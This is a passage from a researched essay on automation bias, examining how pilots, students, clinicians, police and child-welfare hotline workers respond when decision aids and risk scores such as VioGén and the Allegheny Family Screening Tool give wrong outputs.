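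The experiment can't fully isolate the effect of a missing warning, because whenever the software failed to warn about the unsafe medicine, it also gave a false warning about another one. A student who had just dealt with that warning might have concluded that the software was working and had found the problem. The software might have misled fewer students if it had given no warning at all.

Lyell and colleagues also found that when the software was wrong, the students missed 77.8% of unsafe medicines (omission errors) and left out 64.3% of the safe medicines that it had falsely flagged (commission errors). This difference of 13.5 percentage points was statistically significant in only one of three conditions, in which the task was simple and the researchers interrupted it, so it is weak evidence that silence misleads people more than a false alarm does. It is also a poor measure of the software's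 influence, because without the software's checks the students already missed 49.1% of the unsafe medicines but left out only 7.4% of the safe ones. The wrong software therefore added 28.7 points to omission errors and 56.9 points to commission errors, and was responsible for a larger share of the commission errors.

The researchers also varied the workload. Some patients had long histories and eight medicines instead of three, and students had to stop partway through some tasks to calculate a dose. Neither change affected how often the students followed the software's mistakes. This is weak evidence against the attention account, because a busy emergency ward would be a harder test. The longer cases may not have been much harder than the short ones, since students did not miss more errors in them even when no software was checking. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still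 on the screen to remind students where they had been.

### When the screen shows a low number

In both experiments, the aid failed by staying silent. A risk score usually fails by displaying a number, and there is reason to expect that to be worse. Silence leaves open whether the system has considered the case, while a low number implies that it has and found little risk. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is said to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. But a number can also look wrong to the user. A worker who has just heard about a broken arm may be startled by a score of 2 and ask why, while a student watching gauges has nothing to react to when the aid is silent.

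Recordings of real meetings provide some evidence on which reaction is more common. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams decide which maltreatment reports to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings, soon after the county introduced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of a child's removal from home within two years. The county gave randomly chosen teams access to the score. These teams reviewed the family's history, then read and discussed the new report, and opened the score only after reaching an initial view. A report took 12 minutes on average.

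The teams' response to a low score depended on what they had already decided. If they meant to close the report, they accepted the score at once. One worker commented that it "sounds about right", and others treated their work as done. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a team questioning a score that agreed with its own assessment. If the team thought the case was serious, it explained the low score away. Workers attributed a score of 1 to the family's lack of recorded history. In another case, they reasoned that the model could not account for a recent divorce that might have set off a parent's drinking. Both explanations were sensible, since this model, like the other Colorado tool, did not use the new allegation.

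Scores in the middle of the range had little influence. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was unsure about a difficult report got no help from an 8, although children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed the predicted percentages beside the score, but the workers discussed only the number out of 20. The size of a scoring error therefore matters less than where the displayed score falls in the range. If a child who should have had a 19 got a 10, the team would probably disregard the score and rely on its own view, so the child would lose the benefit of a warning. If the screen showed a 2, the team might take it as confirmation that closing the report was right.

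In these meetings, a low score never persuaded a team to drop a planned investigation. Only two decisions changed, both after high scores. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already looking into the family. If faults had lowered those scores to 3 and 4, both reports would probably have stayed closed.

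In such a case, the team would have closed the report even without a score, so the wrong score would not have induced the error, but a correct score would have prevented it. A wrongly low score can therefore do harm by leading people to abandon a good decision or by leaving a bad one uncorrected. Comparing staff who see scores with staff who see none detects the first kind of harm. Detecting the second requires a comparison with staff who see correct scores.

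The order of work probably explains much of this independence. By the time a Douglas County team opened the score, it had already read the history and the report, so a low number could end the discussion but could not reduce how much the team read. The teams also had several people in the room and knew that researchers were filming them. A worker who sees the number first, alone and with a queue of reports waiting, has none of these protections. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their sample was small, and their estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score multiplying the odds of an investigation by anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8.

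Since 2007, Spanish police officers who receive a complaint of partner violence have entered questionnaire answers into VioGén, a system that rates the risk of another assault. The rating helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes the New York Times's account of Lobna Hemid, whom the system rated low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was free the next day. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

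Officers can overrule the rating and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report, officials said officers accept the rating about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) gives the same figure from an audit by the consultancy Eticas, which had only limited data. The 95% covers all ratings, but most ratings are low. An excerpt of the New York Times report in The Living Library reports 92,000 active cases, with 83% of the women classified as facing little risk. If that share also applies to the ratings officers reviewed, they kept at least 78 of every 83 low ratings, or about 94%, even if every rating they changed was a low one.

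This 95% acceptance rate is much closer to automatic acceptance than anything in the Douglas County transcripts, although it would include any officers who questioned the woman and reached the same view themselves. It also doesn't show how often officers accepted wrong ratings. Officers might catch most of those and still accept 95% of all ratings, as long as wrong ratings are uncommon.

A low rating can also influence people who never used the software. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother, Itziar P., who asked a court to forbid her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children while they were staying with him. A judge in that position may mistake a rating endorsed by the police for two separate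 opinions, even if the officer simply accepted what the software computed.

The most quoted figure about VioGén comes from a judicial review of 98 killings, in which the New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of the women (56%) as negligible or low risk. About 83% of all women in the system had such ratings. Dividing each group's share of the deaths by its share of the cases gives 0.68 for the women with low ratings and 2.6 for the others, so women with higher ratings were killed almost four times as often. This estimate is rough because it combines deaths from earlier years with the 2024 caseload. It may also understate how well the ratings separate the two groups, since women with higher ratings should receive more protection. The ratings are evidently informative, but most of the deaths still occurred among women with low ratings because there are so many of them.

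Deaths are also a small part of the harm. Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of the women rated as negligible risk and 14% of those rated as low risk reported being harmed again. If those rates held for the roughly 76,000 women classified as facing little risk, about 6,100 to 10,700 of them would report further harm. Not all of these cases would be omission errors, because a woman's risk can be correctly estimated at 8% and she can still be harmed. Separately, an officer who reads "negligible" is unlikely to picture one woman in twelve being harmed again, and might decide differently if the screen showed that figure.

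Outsiders have had little chance to learn how many of the low ratings that officers accepted were wrong. A criminologist quoted by The Markup calls the published research on VioGén relatively positive, but critics object that the researchers who did it work on the tool with the government. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Eticas offered in 2018 to do a free and confidential internal audit, but the ministry did not approve it. Eticas instead based an external audit on interviews with survivors and public data, including court records of women whose partners had killed them. Such records can show that a low rating preceded a death, but not that the rating changed what the officer did.

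## How a wrong high score leads to a commission error

People often act on wrongly high scores, although these should be easier to catch than wrongly low ones. A low score gives a hotline worker a reason to stop reading, but a high score such as 19 gives her good reason to open the family's file before she sends an investigator. If the 19 rests on an outdated entry, the date in the file will probably show it. Yet in Skitka's flight simulation, the students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted every one.

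### Three explanations

People may act on a flag without looking at anything else. They may check other information, see that it contradicts the flag, and discount it because they trust a computer more than other sources. Or they may prefer acting to doing nothing when they are unsure, whoever recommends the action. Skitka took this last possibility seriously. The aid in the simulation consistently recommended an action, while the gauges generally implied no action or a different one, so a student who liked to act would have looked like one who trusted the aid.

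A researcher can distinguish between these explanations by showing people both the computer's advice and the gauge readings, and telling them how reliable each is. If people go wrong because they don't look at the gauges, their errors should disappear. If they discount the gauges, they should keep siding with the computer even when the gauges are more reliable. If they prefer to act, they should side with whichever source recommends action, and the computer should have little influence when it recommends doing nothing.

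An agency would need a different remedy for each reason a worker acts on a wrong high score. Showing the relevant file entries beside the score would help a worker who doesn't look at the file, but it would do little for one who reads the entries and trusts the score anyway. A worker who prefers to act would probably also send an investigator when the score was low and the caller sounded alarmed.

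### What the scenarios found

Skitka ran this test with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined hearing a loud bang while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which varied in the reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

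The average was 0.01, so the students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. They generally followed the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. This is evidence against discounting and for the idea that people don't look. But the most common individual averages were about −0.33 and +0.33. One cluster of students followed the gauges about two-thirds of the time and another followed the computer about as often, and a hotline could employ both kinds of people.

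The aircraft story could not test the preference for action because both sources recommended turning off an engine. Two other scenarios tested it. In one, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. Half read that the car's computer warned of an overheating engine and advised stopping at once, while the gauges looked normal. The other half read that the gauges showed the engine overheating, while the computer found nothing wrong. In the other scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor and faced the same kind of conflict over an emergency shutdown, which could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours.

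The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. Skitka takes this as further evidence that people don't favour computers, but it is weaker evidence than the aircraft result. The computer recommended action to half of the students and the gauges indicated action to the other half, so a strong preference for action would also produce an average near zero. The reactor results fit that pattern. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, so both groups chose to shut down in about 68% or 69% of cases. The car results leaned the same way in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. The exception was a poor computer with very good gauges, where students mostly followed the gauges whether or not the gauges indicated action.

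Preferences also depended on the stakes. Students in the car scenario preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood, but not if stopping meant getting stranded in a dangerous one. In the reactor scenario, the preference for a shutdown was stronger when an overheating core could release radioactivity.

Skitka calls this an action bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source, but doing so can be the better decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance of overheating before anyone checks, a computer that is right 80% of the time reports it, and gauges that are right 90% of the time do not. If the two sources err independently, the odds of overheating are (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9), or 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A shutdown is worthwhile if the loss it causes is less than 31% of the loss it would prevent. A hotline worker who doubts a score of 19 but sends an investigator anyway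 may be reasoning the same way. Her decision is a commission error when judged by the recalculated score, but more information about the score's reliability might not change it.

People sometimes favour inaction. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research which found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. That would make a worker reluctant to intervene with a family on doubtful grounds. Whether she intervenes probably depends on which mistake she expects to be blamed for.

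The scenarios also don't settle whether people follow wrong instructions because they fail to look at the gauges. The students who read them had no joystick to hold and no time limit, and the page listed the reliability of both the computer and the gauge. Their answers show that people can weigh one against the other when given both reliabilities, but they don't show where the students in the flight simulation were looking when they followed a wrong instruction. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments on "looking but not seeing", which suggest that people sometimes look at information without taking it in.

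In questionnaires from the flight simulation, students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation with omission errors was 0.44, but with only 39 students the difference could be chance. Students who thought that the aid had often given wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text says the opposite, that those who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but students were asked how often the aid had failed. Suspicion may have kept students from following wrong instructions, or they may have become suspicious because they caught more of them.

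### When the evidence needs interpretation

If a computer reports a fire and a gauge reads "normal", anyone who checks the gauge can see the contradiction. Mammograms are less clear, and a radiologist has to look at one to rate it, so a failure to look cannot fully explain why a wrong suggestion misleads her. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten cases and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

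The least experienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of cases with correct suggestions and 19.8% of those with wrong ones. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Their drop was smaller, about 37 percentage points compared with 60, but they still misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Both drops are measured against reading with correct suggestions, not unaided reading, so part of each reflects help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. Some of the wrong suggestions were too low, so these figures mix commission errors with omission errors.

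*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates commission errors by examining false alarms, in which the AI system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without the system. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the AI's marks. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

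The false alarms therefore lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by 40 percentage points but did not lower the very experienced readers' accuracy. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the true effect on experienced readers may not be zero. A reader who stops calling a scan unremarkable also has not yet ordered a test or an operation, so some of the changed ratings might not have led to needless intervention. Still, the experiment suggests that long experience can protect people from false alarms more fully than Dratsch's mixed results imply.

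A wrong figure can also mislead people who don't fully accept it. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55. An expert who first estimated 18% and then saw an AI estimate of 36% would end up at about 26%.

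That matters because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. If her first estimate was right, the expert would wrongly pass the sample for testing, even though she never believed the 36%. None of Skitka's explanations covers her case, because she looked at the sample, gave her own view more weight than the computer's, and had no wish to act. Averaging two independent opinions is usually sensible, but near a threshold it can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. If a judge thinks a defendant's risk is 10% and sees a score that implies 40%, the judge's estimate could cross a threshold in the same way.

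The experts replaced a correct classification with a wrong one in 38 of 560 aided assessments, or about 7%, and a wrong one with a correct one in 29. On average, the AI system still brought their percentages closer to the true values. More experienced experts relied on the system less, while a ten-second limit increased reliance. The experts made 19 wrong reversals with the time limit and 19 without it, but their wrong estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

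The 7% is hard to compare with other rates. It is a share of all aided assessments, although a wrong reversal was possible only when the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. If that was true of a quarter of the assessments, the rate per opportunity would be 27%. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI, and nobody gave a second unaided estimate to check this. The AI also erred in both directions, so an unknown share of the 38 reversals resemble omission errors.

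### The effort of correcting and the authority of a harsh result

People sometimes leave an error uncorrected because that is easier than fixing it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations that an AI system had prepared. They had a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save themselves work. Participants with favourable views of AI left more errors uncorrected than those with negative views, who were more accurate overall even though they also changed some correct annotations. More than half of the participants skipped the survey about attitudes and behaved much like those who favoured AI.

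A hotline can also make correcting a wrongly high score take more effort than following it. In Allegheny, a worker originally needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, but if she followed the score, someone else did the needless investigation.

The direction of a mistake can also affect how credible it seems. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI system. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the participants as more than 1,300 teachers from Greece.

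When teachers revised a harsh mark, their new mark was 22% further from the correct one if they thought an AI had given the original. When the original mark was lenient, believing it came from an AI made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more able and more responsible. The teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence.

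If a harsh mark resembles a wrongly high risk score and a lenient mark resembles a wrongly low one, a computer's authority adds to commission errors but not to omission errors. The analogy is loose, because a teacher who corrects a lenient mark has to take marks away from a student, whereas a worker who corrects a low risk score may be protecting a child. The 22% is the size of the remaining gap, not the share of teachers who failed to correct the mark. It comes from comparing an AI's mark with a colleague's, not with no mark.

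The teachers' behaviour seems to conflict with the aircraft scenario, in which students showed no preference for a computer. One difference is that the students knew how reliable each source was, while the teachers had to guess, and familiarity with technology did not help them guess well. According to Monash Business School, teachers who were younger, held postgraduate qualifications or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. An agency that assigns its most technically confident staff to check high scores may therefore catch fewer wrong ones than it expects.

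### Why some experiments find few errors

Other experiments suggest that people usually resist wrong advice. In one, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each person gave an answer, received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. The public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9% of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

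Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, a statistical model estimates rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These rates still include people whose first answer was already wrong, who had no correct answer to give up. In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's correct answers and 11% of the cadets'. The public did little better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, practice accuracy does not explain the difference between the two groups, because the difference remained when the model accounted for that accuracy.

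The experiment's main comparison probably overstates how stubborn people were. In the results, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But only about half of the rounds offered correct advice, so the 45% covers nearly every round that did. It probably includes many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

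The cadets did not discount advice for coming from a computer. They changed their answers about equally often for an AI and a human analyst, but nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Trusting a tested adviser more is reasonable if the claim about its reliability is true, but it means that a good validation study may make staff more willing to follow the risk scores that are wrong.

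*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) also found considerable resistance to wrong suggestions. Domain experts marked relevant terms in text and labelled them with the help of automated suggestions. When a suggestion picked out the right term but gave it the wrong label, the median expert accepted it unchanged 17% of the time. Experts who accepted a wrong label often seemed to have made a snap judgement based on its name.

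| Experiment | Wrong advice followed | Counted as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight aid | 65% | wrong instructions |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescriptions | 64% | safe medicines with a false warning |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, public | 18% | easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* | 17% | wrong labels on correctly marked terms |
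| *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets | 8% | easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 7% | all aided assessments |

The different denominators account for some of this spread, but a large gap remains between the first two rows and the rest. Track record may explain part of that gap, because people can become less watchful when an aid is usually right. Skitka's aid was right in 88 of its 94 messages, while the AI advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. But track record can't explain all of it, since the prescribing software was wrong for half of the patients it checked and students still followed most of its false warnings.

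Having to answer before seeing the advice may have helped participants in the aircraft experiment, because advice that contradicts your own answer is easy to notice. The students in the flight and prescribing experiments had no earlier answer to compare with the advice. Other demands on attention may also matter. An expert can check a label by reading the term beside it, and a pilot can check a gauge with a glance, but Skitka's students had to keep a marker on a moving target at the same time. The prescribing students had to open a drug reference and read the entry.

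No one has varied all of these features in a single experiment, so their separate effects remain uncertain. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found similar disagreement across studies of AI advice, even among those that automated the same amount of the task. They blame poor descriptions of tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with intended users. A hotline worker often sees the score before she has formed a view and has other reports waiting, so her situation is more like the flight simulation than the aircraft experiment. But she also has the caller's account and relevant experience, which Skitka's students lacked.

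### How the mechanism differs from omission

The experts who labelled text were good at rejecting wrong suggestions but worse at noticing what the suggestions left out. Among the terms for which the software would make no suggestion, the median expert who saw suggestions marked 58%, compared with 74% for experts who worked without them. An expert can check a wrong label against the term it is attached to, but to find a missing label she has to search the text without knowing whether there is anything to find. Similarly, a hotline worker who sees a surprising score of 19 can ask what in the family's record produced it, but a score of 6 gives her no particular entry to look for.

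Skitka concludes that commission and omission errors are more alike than different, because both begin when people watch less closely and leave the job to the aid. This explanation is plausible for a busy cockpit, where one overloaded student could make both errors within a minute, but it leaves out the preference for action, which affects the two errors in opposite ways. A worker who would rather investigate than risk missing a child is more likely to act on a wrongly high score and less likely to accept a wrongly low one. Closer attention would help her avoid both errors, but she might still send an investigator after reading the whole file and concluding that the score of 19 was probably wrong.

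## What hotline workers did when the displayed score was wrong

During the first 17 months of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, from August 2016 to December 2017, a software fault made many of the risk scores shown to Allegheny County's hotline workers too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the workers' decisions in this period. No agency could ethically plant such errors in real reports of child abuse to see what its staff would do. The workers were deciding about real families, with a caller's account and a file to consult, so their decisions test for both commission and omission errors under conditions that a flight simulation cannot reproduce.

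### A fault that mainly hid risk

The tool queries the county's databases in real time for its inputs. During the study period, some queries wrongly returned zero. If a mother had been named in four earlier reports, the model might receive a zero instead, and the score would usually be too low. A zero could also raise the score if it replaced a value that would have lowered it. The screen showed only the score, so workers could not see which inputs were wrong.

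To find the wrong scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each displayed score with the recalculated score. They left out reports without a displayed score, the 19% that the law required the county to investigate, and the 19% of the remainder that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports containing 27,575 records of individual children. They used reports from January 2015 to July 2016 to see how workers had decided before they had the tool.

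In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues reanalysed 10,946 reports from the same 17 months and found that only 22% of the displayed scores matched the recalculated score exactly. Most of the others were close, and about 10% were off by more than five points. But even a small discrepancy could change what the worker had to do. If a child's placement score was displayed as 17 instead of 18, the report could lose its "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker could then close it without a supervisor's approval.

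| What was wrong on the screen | Reports | Error it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 5,836 | Omission |
| Score too high | 2,652 | Commission |
| Mandatory label missing | 1,958 | Omission |
| Mandatory label shown wrongly | 41 | Commission |

Some reports appear in the table twice, because a report whose score was too low was often missing its label as well. The fault removed 1,958 of the 2,849 labels that should have appeared and added only 41 that should not have. The study therefore has plenty of evidence about missing labels but very little about false ones.

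### When the score was too low

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in nearly 60% of those whose scores were too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. Workers also screened in around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

The reports that should have carried the mandatory label are a harder test. Workers screened these in at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, such as a 6 instead of a 19. Some of these reports may still have shown a high number, because the screen displayed the higher of the placement and re-referral scores. Even so, workers could close a report that had lost its label without asking anyone, and they apparently closed such reports no more often than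 correctly labeled ones.

In the follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues used a regression to compare reports with the same recalculated score, rather than grouping them by displayed score, and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers screened in more of the reports whose displayed scores were too low, whereas they would have screened in fewer if the scores had misled them. The odds were about 70% higher than for correctly scored reports. If workers would have screened in half of the correctly scored reports, they would have screened in about 63% of the underestimated ones.

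Workers closed about two in five of the underestimated reports in the 11 to 15 band. Judged by the recalculated score, those closures were omission errors. The low displayed score may not have caused them, since workers also closed about a third of the reports that carried the mandatory label.

### When the score was too high

Workers screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those wrongly labelled mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that workers were more likely to override a label when it was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval.

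That conclusion rests on very few reports. If the first analysis had about as many falsely labeled reports as the follow-up, which had 41, workers screened in about 23 of them. At the rate for correctly labeled reports, they would have screened in about 27. A difference of four reports could easily be chance, and the 95% margin of error on the 57% figure is about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

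The more informative comparison is with similar reports that had no label. In the follow-up, a false label together with an inflated score raised the odds of an investigation about 2.4-fold, which would move a report from an even chance of investigation to about 71%. The p-value was 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold that De-Arteaga and colleagues had set. Investigations of falsely labelled reports also seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, as one would expect if some were needless. The follow-up describes this as a hint of commission errors, a more cautious reading than the first paper's.

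Workers may have overridden false labels slightly more often than true ones and still have opened investigations that they would not have opened without the label. Closing a report meant persuading a supervisor, so some workers may have opened an investigation because it seemed less trouble, even if they did not believe the label.

Below the top band, workers hardly corrected scores that were too high. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, they screened in about 30% of those with inflated scores, much the same as for correct scores. By the same test used to clear them of omission errors, they appear to have followed the displayed score. The regression showed a small effect in the same direction, with an inflated display raising the odds of an investigation by about 19% among reports with the same recalculated score. Investigators accepted these families for services no less often than comparable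 ones, so the extra investigations may have been justified.

The title of both papers, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, fits the evidence on omission much better than the evidence on commission. The data don't support the conclusion that workers protect families from needless investigations as reliably as they protect children from missed ones, so it is misleading to say only that workers override wrong scores.

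The difference has several possible explanations. The scores that were too high may have been wrong by only a point or two, leaving little to correct. Workers may also have preferred to investigate when in doubt, which would counter wrongly low scores but not wrongly high ones. Finally, wrongly low scores may have been easier to notice. When a query wrongly returned zero, workers could still find the missing history in the file, but there was often no such entry to contradict an inflated score.

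The hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, but this may not be true of other decision-makers. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to go along with recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. The comparison is limited because a sentencing recommendation is not a risk score, and judges face different consequences from hotline workers.

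### Did the workers really catch the errors?

Correcting wrong scores cannot fully explain the omission result. If workers had only recovered the correct scores, they would have screened in these reports as often as correctly scored ones, but the odds were 70% higher. The first paper shows a similar excess. Workers screened in 71% of all the reports that should have carried the mandatory label but only 66% of those that did carry a label, so they must have screened in more than 71% of the reports that had lost their label.

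One possible explanation, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, is that the affected families were at greater risk than even the recalculated score indicated. The fault was not random, and the researchers could partly predict from other data which scores it would distort. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so nobody could apply it to reports from before the tool was introduced to see how workers had treated similar families then.

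Another explanation is that the decision to investigate may have affected the recalculated score. Some displayed and recalculated scores differed because the case records had changed in the meantime. For example, the person identified as the perpetrator when the call came in might not be the person identified later. An investigation can cause such changes. Suppose a worker screens in a report with a correct score of 13, and the investigator finds that the mother's new partner has a criminal record. Once he is added to the file, the model scores the report 16. The original 13 now looks like an underestimate that the worker noticed, although it was right given the information available at the time. If the worker had closed the report, nobody would have found out about the partner and the score would have stayed at 13.

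De-Arteaga and colleagues do not raise this objection, but they argue that the faulty queries were the main problem and that ordinary changes in the records are less likely to affect the score substantially. That is a good answer where the gap is large. It is weaker for the comparison of 60% with 30%, which counts a score as too low even if it was off by a single point.

Later changes to the records probably account for some of the gap, but it would be surprising if they accounted for all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 reports displayed scores of 11 to 15, half of them apparently too low, and workers screened in 300 of that half and 150 of the other. Assume also that workers could not tell whether a displayed score was too low, and screened in 45% of reports either way. For later changes alone to produce the gap, 136 of the 286 investigated reports whose scores had not been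 too low, almost half, would have had to gain at least a point, with no similar change in the closed reports. Researchers could settle the matter by repairing only the faulty queries and leaving the rest of the record as it stood on the day of the call.

The hotline workers' decisions can also be checked against what social workers decided later. After a report is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county opened cases for more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had picked out families with serious problems. According to an older version of the county's public page, the county does not share the score beyond call screening, so the displayed score should not have influenced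 the social worker.

Acceptance for service is a limited check on the hotline workers' decisions. The same agency makes both decisions and can draw on the same records, so a family with a long history may look serious to both the hotline worker and the investigator, regardless of how much danger the child is in now. An accepted case also generates new records, which could raise the recalculated score and make the original look too low. Nobody visited the families whose reports the workers closed, so acceptance for service can't show how many children they missed.

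The recalculated score doesn't measure harm either, so a worker who agreed with it rather than the displayed score may have been choosing one imperfect forecast over another.

The largest gap in the evidence is what the same workers would have decided without the wrong score. They always had the caller's account and the file, so they would have screened in more high-risk reports than low-risk ones even without the tool. The difference between 60% and 30% therefore shows that the displayed score did not determine every decision, but it doesn't show that the score had no influence. If the workers would have screened in 75% of the underestimated reports without a score, the wrong scores would have caused a net 15 omission errors per 100 such reports, and the published comparison would look the same.

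Before the tool was introduced in August 2016, workers screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. As a group, high-risk reports were therefore more likely to be investigated with the faulty tool than with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most reports that lost their label still had fairly high displayed scores, so workers still had some indication of the risk. They also suggest that the tool may have led workers to look more closely at past signs of risk in the records. Both effects would have helped offset the fault, and the data can't separate them from the harm that a particular wrong score did.

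### Why the low scores did less damage than expected

De-Arteaga and colleagues conjecture that three features of the hotline may have helped. They studied past decisions, so they could not vary the features one at a time to test this.

First, workers had access to the original records. The queries that fed the model were broken, but a worker could open the same data system and read the family's history correctly. This makes the fault a fairly lenient test of the workers. If a clerk had entered the history wrongly, or if it had been only in another state's files, the worker would have had no better information than the model used.

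Experience may also have mattered. Many of the workers had learned to screen reports before the hotline adopted the tool, so they knew how to do it without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. This question has become more important over time because anyone who joined after August 2016 has worked with a score from the start.

The third feature is that the tool did not explain its score. If the tool had listed its inputs, a worker might have noticed that the list showed no previous reports for a family with a thick file. But the list might also have discouraged her from opening the file, making an omission error more likely.

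De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a list of inputs might have let workers detect the fault, which implies that they had not detected it. Apparently no one at the hotline realised that the software was broken, but the workers' decisions still partly made up for thousands of low scores. In Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation published just after the study period, several screeners complained that the system was slow and sometimes timed out, and one wanted the score to be more visible. These complaints were about access to the score rather than its accuracy. The delay may even have helped if workers used the wait to read the file and form their own view.

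People who have general reasons to give any score limited weight can override a wrong score without suspecting that it is wrong. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues recorded had such reasons, mainly that the model lacked context and relied too much on old data, though they showed no objection to algorithms in principle. A worker who reasons this way will correct some faulty scores by accident, but she will also override some correct ones and has no particular reason to report a fault.

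Interviews and records from Allegheny suggest that workers did not depart from the score haphazardly. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that workers reduced the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. In the sample used in the follow-up to the fault study, workers with the tool screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of nine percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate that if the county had screened in the same number of reports strictly by displayed score, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

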